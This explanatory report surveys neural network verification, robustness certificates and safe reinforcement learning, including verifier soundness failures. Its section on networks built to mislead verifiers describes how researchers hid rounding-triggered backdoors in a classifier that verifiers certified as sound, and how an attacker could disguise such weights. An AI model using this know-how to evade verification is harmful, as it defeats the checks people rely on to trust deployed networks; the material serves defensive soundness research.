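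The overall share of 94 percent is a weaker measure of the state of the field. Almost a third of the questions are about two tiny text classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91 percent. Research groups, including the winners, also propose the benchmarks. They often remove questions that are too easy and set the time limits, which in the regular track of 2026 averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per question, depending on the benchmark. A higher share in one year may therefore only mean that the questions were easier.

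Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote most of the code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN and over 400 more than the next tool. Its success shows that AI can now quickly build a verifier close to the best, but it mostly combines known techniques and did not greatly extend the range of networks that verifiers can handle.

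VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some properties allow a change to a single value in the input image and others allow changes to every value, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes could be. So the result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not how strong an attack the network withstands.

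MetaRoom gives a better sense of scale because its changes are physical camera movements. The network must recognize an object in a room while the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which is steadier than any robot could hold it. For larger changes, verifiers often find that the network isn't robust. The most accurate of the traffic sign networks recognizes 96 percent of German signs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties tested on these networks, and no tool proved any of the properties.

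### Training networks for verification

Networks are easier to verify if developers train them with verification in mind. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over all permitted changes to each training picture, whereas ordinary training reduces only the error on the pictures themselves. The simplest version sends intervals through the network at every training step and penalizes the network whenever the resulting intervals allow a wrong answer. The network then learns weights for which even loose bounds are enough for verification.

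But intervals exaggerate the danger, and a network trained only on them loses a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two kinds of error:

error = (1 − w) · (error under an actual attack) + w · (upper bound from intervals)

A small w favors accuracy, and a large w makes the network easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

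| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

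Training a network to withstand small changes to its input lowers its accuracy so much that few developers would accept it for a product. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, classifies only 57 percent correctly, and the verifier can certify just over a third of the pictures.

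Verification time is also becoming a limit. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of its pictures. If all of those were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6 percent, compared with at most 72.6 percent for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier proved robustness for a smaller share of its pictures.

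### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it uses only a network's outputs, not its internal structure. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy picture, repeats this many times with new noise, and returns the most common answer.

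Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies of a picture. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r also moves the noisy copies, but the old and new copies still overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the share of "cat" answers cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. As long as this share is above one half, "cat" remains the most common answer. The answer of g therefore cannot change within the distance

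R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.25, the classifier still labels at least 84 percent of the noisy copies as cats. At a distance of 0.5, the guaranteed share falls to one half, so R = 0.5.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or change all 150,528 values of a typical photograph by about 0.0013 each, which is a third of one brightness step.

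The theorem is proven, but nobody knows p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a value that lies below the true p with 99.9 percent confidence, so each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. More samples allow higher confidence but never certainty. The sample size also limits the distance R, which cannot exceed about 0.95 when σ = 0.25, even if all 100,000 copies are classified as cats.

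The smoothing theorem is about g, whose exact answer depends on infinitely many noisy copies of a picture. A program can only sample these copies, so it may occasionally return a different answer from g, and it has to run the network many times for each picture. A verifier's proof applies to the network f itself and leaves no such chance of error.

Smoothing works on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test pictures against changes up to a total distance of 0.5. Their smoothed network classified 67 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 76 percent for an ordinary network of the same design. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the certified share to 71 percent by using an existing image generator to remove the noise that smoothing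 adds before passing the picture to an existing classifier. These figures aren't comparable with those for certified training, which limit the change to each pixel instead of the total distance.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. Their central operation, attention, determines how much each word (or part of an image) draws on every other. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose they are x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product, −x², is never positive, but a method that bounds each factor separately has to allow for a product as high as 1. Attention also involves exponentials and division, which loosen the bounds further.

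To get tighter bounds on the products, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, similar to the adjustable slopes in α,β-CROWN.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled a smaller share of properties on the vision transformer benchmark than on any other. It proved 123 of the 200 properties, each within 100 seconds. The benchmark's two networks have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but the designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to reveal whether a tool reports false proofs.

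In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues allowed every number in the embeddings to change by up to ε and asked whether parts of the model called attention heads would still focus on the same word.

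They tested two heads in the first layer that, according to earlier research, detect repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they allowed changes of up to ε = 0.0005. One head provably kept its focus in all 60, and the other in only one. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head in any sentence.

The first-layer results follow from formulas alone. For deeper layers and the model's output, Zhang and colleagues approximate the model by a linear function and add an error term, which they estimate from samples and double for safety. Because samples can miss the largest error, these results are not proofs, though Zhang and colleagues call them sound and an extensive search found no counterexample. The method also becomes less precise as models grow. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, it certified 41 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search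 for counterexamples suggested that up to 91 percent might be robust.

### The gap in size

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Today's best models are far more capable, and their developers usually don't publish parameter counts.

Memory is one obstacle to scaling verifiers. To bound a layer of 10,000 units in terms of the 150,528 values in a photograph, a verifier may need 1.5 billion coefficients for the linear upper bounds alone, or about 6 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard programs have to keep such matrices on a single GPU. They spread the matrices over several GPUs by adapting techniques used to train large models.

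More memory will not solve the whole problem, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16 but left 77 open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs the property covers and how much each layer loosens the verifier's bounds. A language model also writes its answer one word at a time and feeds each word back in as input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover every possible continuation. The bounds could loosen further at each step, as they do for neural controllers.

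### The gap in property

Even a perfectly scalable verifier would leave a second gap, because most of the results above show only that small changes to an input do not change the output. For language models, Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 move a word's embedding only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest other word. The original text is therefore the only text a user could type that the proof covers. If the model answers it with a dangerous recipe, a robustness proof would show only that small changes to the embeddings do not change that answer.

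The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to a property that people care about. One of its classifiers has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. For each such question, the researchers generated rewordings and drew a box around their embeddings. The classifier had to label every point in the box as that kind of question. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 verification problems for this classifier and a similar one for medical queries, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

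These two classifiers have only 128 hidden units each. The proofs do not cover the separate language model that produces the embeddings, rewordings that fall outside the box, or what the chatbot answers once the classifier has recognized the question. A counterexample may also be a point that no real sentence maps to.

Researchers have found a partial substitute for a missing specification in networks that process images. They train a generator to produce a road scene from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control everything else in the scene, then feed the picture to a network that estimates the distance. A verifier can then check whether the estimate matches the original distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 such questions, proving 8 properties and finding counterexamples to 12, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. The proofs cover only pictures the generator can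 produce, which may differ from real roads.

A specification language introduced for the 2026 competition also lets a property compare two networks or two runs of the same network, but the property must still be a formula about numbers. For a distance, the generator supplies the correct number. To use the same method on a language model's honesty, researchers would need a generator that produced conversations along with a correct numerical measure of each answer's honesty.

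## When a verifier's answer is wrong

Several of the best-known verifiers were designed to be sound but have reported false properties as proved. Some of these errors come from rounding, which the companion survey to the 2015 priorities had listed as a hazard, and others come from ordinary programming mistakes.

### Three versions of one network

When someone claims to have verified "the network", they could mean any of three things:

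- **The exact network** is the mathematical function, computed with real numbers and no rounding.
- **The verifier's network** is what the verifier computes while it looks for a proof. It usually rounds its numbers and may merge layers to save time.
- **The deployed network** is the program that runs in the product, on a particular chip and with a particular software library.

Verifiers aim to prove things about the exact network, but users depend on the deployed one. The two can differ even in a very short calculation. A 32-bit number, a common format for neural networks, holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of operations therefore matters:

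(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and a GPU splits such a sum among many small processors. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the library and even the number of inputs the network handles at once, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if it is right about the exact network, and practically sound if it is right about every output the deployed network could produce. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers gets 1 in both calculations above, so it is right about the exact network but can be wrong about a network deployed with 32-bit numbers.

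### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in networks that nobody had designed to mislead a verifier. They trained two small image classifiers to withstand slight changes, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. They then used MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on mixed-integer programming, to find pictures for which each network was provably robust. For each picture they went through three steps:

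1. They darkened the picture until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. If they changed the brightness by another ten-millionth, the proof failed.
2. They had MIPVerify find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. They added random noise of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, keeping whatever brought the deployed network closer to an error, for up to 1,000 rounds.

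An attempt succeeded if it found a picture within the permitted range that the deployed network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. Jia and Rinard tried 32 pictures from each collection on five ways of computing a network's convolutional layers in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, 16 on digits and 66 on CIFAR-10. At least one attempt succeeded for each method on each collection. The Winograd method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the third step wasn't necessary, because rounding alone had already changed the answer.

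These networks were ordinary, but the first step had moved each picture to the very edge of what the network could withstand. The third step always worked if the correct answer's score was ahead by less than about 0.0000008, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.0003. In networks like these, a property that holds by a comfortable margin is probably safe from rounding errors. Looser bounds provide such a margin by accident. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so it did not wrongly certify any of them.

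Jia and Rinard warn that developers can't guarantee robustness despite rounding errors by claiming slightly less than they verified, such as verifying a network for input changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. A network's weights can magnify rounding errors to any size.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors inside the solver a verifier relies on. Szász and colleagues later ran this network through eight verifier configurations, and three of them (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) missed its harmful behavior.

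Szász and colleagues went further and exploited the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. They added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers, to a digit classifier that was 98.11 percent accurate. A single unit controls the backdoor. In one version, this unit computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers, and the network works normally, but with 32-bit numbers it is 0, which activates the backdoor and reduces accuracy to 0.11 percent.

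In three other versions, the backdoor depends on the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran these in eight environments that differed in library, processor and the number of images handled at once. They also gave all four versions to ten verifier configurations, with 100 test images each. In the table, ω is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect (2²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁵³ for 64-bit).

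| Sum in the hidden unit | Exact value | Backdoor opens if the result is | Environments where it opened | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 0 | All with 32-bit numbers | 10 of 10 |
| ω in four parts, + 1, − ω in four parts, all repeated 15 times | 15 | not 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 terms of 2/512, + ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| 512 terms of 1, + ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

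The first row describes the version aimed at 32-bit numbers. The trigger was reversed for the one configuration that itself used 32-bit numbers, so that the backdoor opens if the result is 1. The backdoor is then open in the exact network too, so this verifier was wrong even about that network.

In all the other cases where a verifier missed the backdoor, its answer was correct for the exact network, in which the backdoor stays inactive. A deployed network can behave unpredictably. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network in the second row misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once, so an inspector who tested it in batches of ten would have found nothing wrong.

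These attacks require control over the weights and some knowledge of where the network will run, so a company that verifies its own network is at little risk. They matter when someone must decide whether to accept a stranger's network because a verifier has approved it, which is the case Jia and Rinard had in mind. A weight of 16,777,216 would look suspicious, but they point out that an attacker can split an extreme factor into factors of 10 spread over several layers.

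### Hidden counterexamples and programming mistakes

A bug in a verifier can produce wrong answers without an attacker, and it can go unnoticed for years. If one tool reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute, nobody knows whether the proof is real. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore made test questions with known answers. For each one, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted range and trained a network to answer wrongly there but correctly at the other points they tried. They kept the counterexample only if a strong search, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, failed to find it. This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any reported proof for one of these questions is false.

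| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh units and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from runs that split the problem by units. When they split the input range instead, their false proofs fell to 7 and 4. PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the vision transformers, on which the older Marabou made 19 of its 29 errors.

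Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a library that both use to compute bounds. The library mishandled average pooling, which shrinks a picture by sliding a small window across it and recording the average at each stop. Its code always moved the window by the window's own width, so if a network used a different step, the library computed bounds for the wrong network without warning. The developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Since the two verifiers shared the mistake, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. The mistake did not depend on the planted counterexamples, so it could also have led to false proofs about ordinary networks with overlapping windows.

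The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with Gurobi, a commercial solver. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property of the vision transformer benchmark, and these later turned out to be unsound. No other tool found a counterexample, so the usual comparison of the tools' results did not reveal the errors. ACT's 200 proofs on that benchmark in 2026 could also be unsound without the comparison revealing it.

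### Conflicting answers in the competition

VNN-COMP detects errors mainly through disagreements between tools. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organizers run the network on the counterexample. If the network violates the property on that input, the proof was wrong; otherwise, the counterexample was wrong. Penalties for wrong answers can outweigh the points for correct ones. In 2026 NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 questions about text classifiers correctly and 86 incorrectly, and scored zero on that benchmark as a result.

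Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for 8 of the 13 tools in the regular track that year:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts are a poor measure of soundness. They combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Agate's developer, for example, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts also omit every false proof that no other tool refuted.

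The competition now includes 60 questions of the SoundnessBench type, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. NeuralSAT got eight of them wrong. α,β-CROWN got one wrong and lost first place on the benchmark because of that error. Vibecheck, the verifier written mostly by AI, came first and had no incorrect results in the whole regular track. That is a good record for a two-month-old program and is evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but testing doesn't prove it.

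Rounding also affects the competition. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. Under a strict rule, which required a clear violation on the organizers' machine, the tools had 62 incorrect results. When the organizers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number rose to 495. SobolBox accounted for 437 of these, but it judges properties from samples and does not claim to be sound. The other four tools affected, CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, lost a total of 51 proofs that the strict rule had accepted.

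Those 51 proofs may well be correct, because the tolerance slightly changes the property, and a network can satisfy the original property but violate the relaxed one. As a compromise for 2026, the organizers require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted range, and they compute its output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. This makes the results repeatable, though they still depend on the software, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge.

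### Remedies and their costs

**Outward rounding** is the most practical protection against numerical error. The exact sum 16,777,216 + 1 lies between two neighboring 32-bit numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. A verifier that rounds outward uses these as its lower and upper bounds. After it subtracts 16,777,216, the range is 0 to 2, which contains the exact value and both results a computer might return. Outward rounding requires more computation, and its wider bounds prove fewer properties. PyRAT's developers, for instance, promise this soundness only on ordinary processors, not on the GPUs that make large networks manageable.

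Outward rounding also guarantees correct bounds only for the exact network, unless the verifier knows the order of operations. If the verifier subtracts first, nothing needs rounding, both bounds equal 1, and the range misses the 0 that a deployed network might compute. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with any fixed rounding rule, and that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not prevent it. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. They advise running the network in an environment where the order never changes and having the verifier follow that order exactly. The proof then applies only to that environment, so switching to a new chip or a faster library requires verifying the network again.

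**Exact arithmetic** avoids rounding by computing with fractions, but the numbers get longer with every multiplication. A product of two 24-digit binary numbers can have 48 digits, and a value that passes through ten layers can need more than 240. Jia and Rinard doubted that this would be fast enough for the huge number of operations in a network. The preliminary bounds would also have to be calculated exactly. Even then, the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

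Quantized networks remove the difference between the exact and the deployed network. Quantization restricts weights and values to evenly spaced numbers. If both are multiples of 1/16, for example, every product, and so every sum of products, is a multiple of 1/256. If the computer's total error is less than half of that, about 0.002, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact value, whatever the order of the additions. Verification can then be both sound and complete. However, developers have to accept coarser numbers, and researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust and how to verify them. The method also doesn't help with networks already deployed in another format.

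None of these three remedies would have prevented the pooling mistake. Testing can catch some bugs of this kind with little effort. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the computed values fall within the verifier's bounds. This can expose a wrong bound but cannot show that all bounds are right, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

**Proof production** offers stronger protection. With each answer, the verifier provides a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to Marabou in 2022. For linear constraints, a certificate can be a list of multipliers. Take the two-unit network from the earlier sections, in the case where both units are on, so that y = 2x₁. A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5, but the inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 1. The certificate for this case is the number 2. The checker multiplies x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and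 obtains y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multiplier. For a complete proof, the checker also has to confirm that the cases together cover every possibility.

A hard question may involve many thousands of cases, each with its own multipliers, so certificates can become very large. Developers also have to build proof production into each verifier separately. Requiring certificates in the competition, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal, would solve the problem of false proofs that nobody can refute.

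The checker is a program and may contain bugs, so the last step is to verify it in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. This is far easier than verifying α,β-CROWN, because a checker only does arithmetic on a finished certificate and contains no search or GPU code. It is also practical for a checker to use exact fractions. A team could instead verify a simple certifier, a program that computes bounds directly, but they would then have to prove every speed improvement correct as well. This work used to require scarce experts, but the AI-written software proofs of 2026 suggest that it will become much cheaper.

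A verified checker still depends on a correct description of the network. If the program that translates the network file into constraints misreads the pooling window, the verifier can produce a valid certificate for the wrong network, and the checker will accept it. The team therefore has to verify the translation, along with the rounding and order of operations on the machine where the network will run.

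## Guarantees for an agent that learns by trial and error

Neural network verifiers analyze networks that have finished training. An agent that learns by trial and error is harder to analyze because its behavior keeps changing and it can do damage before it learns not to. In reinforcement learning, the usual form of this learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favors the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers can try to prove that the agent will behave well after enough trials, or they can limit its actions so that it stays safe whatever it learns. Proofs about learning guarantee good behavior only after enormous numbers of trials, and such proofs are often impossible even in theory. Limiting actions works well, provided the designers already know enough about the environment to tell which actions are dangerous.

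### How many trials a guarantee needs

Russell and colleagues criticized "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning guarantees for needing prohibitively large samples. These guarantees are "approximate" because they allow an error of up to ε, and "probable" because they allow a probability δ that the error is larger.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a robot fails at a task. The developer runs n independent trials and takes the observed share of failures as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by ε or more:

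P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). To estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, the developer needs about 26,500 trials (5.3 / 0.0002). Running that many is easy in a simulator and possible for some real robots.

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If the robot fails with probability p, n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion trials without a failure, and 99 percent confidence takes 4.6 billion. A thousand robots, each completing one trial a minute, day and night, would need almost six years to reach three billion. The developer would have to start the count again after any change to the software.

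These figures are for testing one fixed behavior, but a learning agent has to compare many. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the number of samples needed in an environment with S states and A possible actions, where each attempt at the task lasts H steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number grows in proportion to S · A · H³ / ε², so doubling the length of the task multiplies it by eight. The formula also assumes that the states are few enough to list, but a camera image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

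### From a temporal formula to a reward

Before anyone can guarantee that an agent learns a task, someone has to state the task. Rewards are an awkward way to do this, because designers have to guess which numbers will lead to the behavior they want. Linear temporal logic, the most common kind of temporal logic, lets them write the task directly. "Always not crash, and eventually reach the goal" becomes

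□¬crash ∧ ◇goal

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". A program can translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and remembers what matters for the task. This formula needs three states:

- *searching*, while the agent has neither crashed nor reached the goal;
- *done*, once it has reached the goal without crashing;
- *failed*, from the first crash onward, even if the agent had already reached the goal.

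The agent satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters *done* and stays there forever.

The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment. If the agent moves on a grid of 81 squares, combining it with a three-state automaton gives 243 states, each a pair such as "square 14, searching". From the pair, the agent can tell whether it has already reached the goal, which may change its best move from that square. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities to do this, because it can run the automaton as it acts.

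Finally, the designers give a reward of 1 for each step in *done* and 0 for every other step. Over an endless run, the average reward is 1 if the agent satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected average reward is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

Most learning algorithms, however, discount later rewards instead of maximizing an average. They multiply each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal earns a single reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. A safe route of 200 steps is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A route of 10 steps with a 50 percent chance of a crash is worth about 0.45, so the agent learns to take the dangerous route. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the safe route worth more, but how high γ must be depends on probabilities the agent doesn't know. In *A Framework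 for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no discounted reward produces the right policy for "eventually reach the goal" under all possible probabilities.

Average rewards avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates temporal formulas into average rewards without changing which policy is best. The resulting algorithm approaches the best policy in the long run, but there is no guarantee of how close it will be after any particular number of trials.

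### Why no number of trials may be enough

For most temporal formulas, such a guarantee cannot exist. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. For example, an agent could have two buttons. In the first environment, each press of the left button takes the agent to the goal with a tiny probability p, and each press of the right button makes it crash with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped.

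An agent that always presses the correct button will reach the goal eventually, with probability 1. An agent that always presses the wrong one will certainly crash. Until something happens, though, the two environments look identical, and the chance that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)^N. In that case the agent can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it needs

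N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. The developers don't know p, and any N they choose will be too small if p is small enough.

Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair for every formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. Such formulas include all the usual uses of "always" and "eventually". They also ran existing algorithms on the two-button problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

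Alur and colleagues independently proved the same result for "always stay safe". Their argument resembles a choice between two machines, one that never breaks and one that has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking at each step. If the machine must run forever, this small difference changes its probability of staying safe from 1 to 0, and a short trial would almost certainly not reveal it.

A deadline removes the difficulty in theory. If the agent has only 1,000 steps and p is one in a billion, it will almost certainly fail whichever button it presses, so both choices are nearly optimal. If p is large enough to matter within 1,000 steps, the agent will soon see its effect. Yang and colleagues prove that PAC learning is possible for exactly those formulas whose truth is always determined within a fixed number of steps.

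The negative result matters in practice even though no real robot runs forever. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for ten years makes about three billion of them. Since the number of samples needed can grow with H³, where H is the number of decisions, a guarantee for the robot's whole working life would be possible in principle but would require far too many samples to be practical.

It also helps if the developers know a lower limit on the probability of every possible event, because they can then work out how long the agent has to wait before it can rule an event out. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces this knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, its algorithm assumes that no possible event is less likely than 1/2ᵏ, and it also sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. At some stage the guess becomes correct. After that, the chances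 of failure in successive stages shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so only finitely many stages will go wrong, and from some point on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

Nobody can tell when the agent has found an optimal policy without knowing the environment's probabilities. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On the benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues examined most closely, the agent found an optimal policy long before anyone could have certified it, because the proven bounds on the policy's chance of success began to converge only around stage 16.

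### Programs with gaps

Designers can avoid many of these problems with partial programs, which fix part of an agent's behavior and let the agent learn the rest. Russell and colleagues cite David Andre and Russell's 2002 work on partial programs.

A program for a delivery robot might consist of four fixed steps: check the battery, fetch a parcel, carry it to the door and put it down. The designer leaves open only which way to turn at each corridor junction. The agent learns good routes from experience, but it cannot learn to skip the battery check because the program doesn't make that step optional. A verifier can prove "the robot checks its battery before every trip" by considering every possible choice of turns. The proof needs no samples and holds from the first day of training.

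Such a proof is mainly about the program. To show that the robot never runs out of power on the way, the designer would also need to know how fast the battery drains and how long the longest permitted route is. The fixed part can also rule out good solutions the designer didn't think of, such as carrying two parcels at once.

### How a shield works

A shield blocks only a learning agent's dangerous actions and leaves the agent itself unchanged. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training, using a safety formula and a rough model of the environment. For example, suppose a robot starts on square A of a nine-square grid and can move to any neighboring square, and the formula is "never enter the pit".

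| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F (ice) |
| G | H (gusts) | I (pit) |

On the ice, the robot slides into the pit whatever it does. On H, a gust of wind may blow it into the pit.

1. The designers turn the formula into an automaton. Here it only has to record whether the robot has entered the pit.
2. They list every square that could follow each move. The list contains no probabilities, so it doesn't matter how often the wind blows.
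3. A program treats the problem as a game against the environment, which always picks the worst outcome on the list. The program marks the pit as lost, then marks every square from which each available move could lead to a lost square. In the first round this adds F and H. In the second round it adds nothing, because C, E and G all still have a safe move.
4. The shield permits a move only if all its possible outcomes are squares that the program has not marked. It therefore blocks four moves: down from C, right and down from E, and right from G.

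The robot can learn any behavior that uses the remaining 12 moves. A simpler filter that blocked only moves straight into the pit would have let it step onto the ice, where no action could keep it out of the pit.

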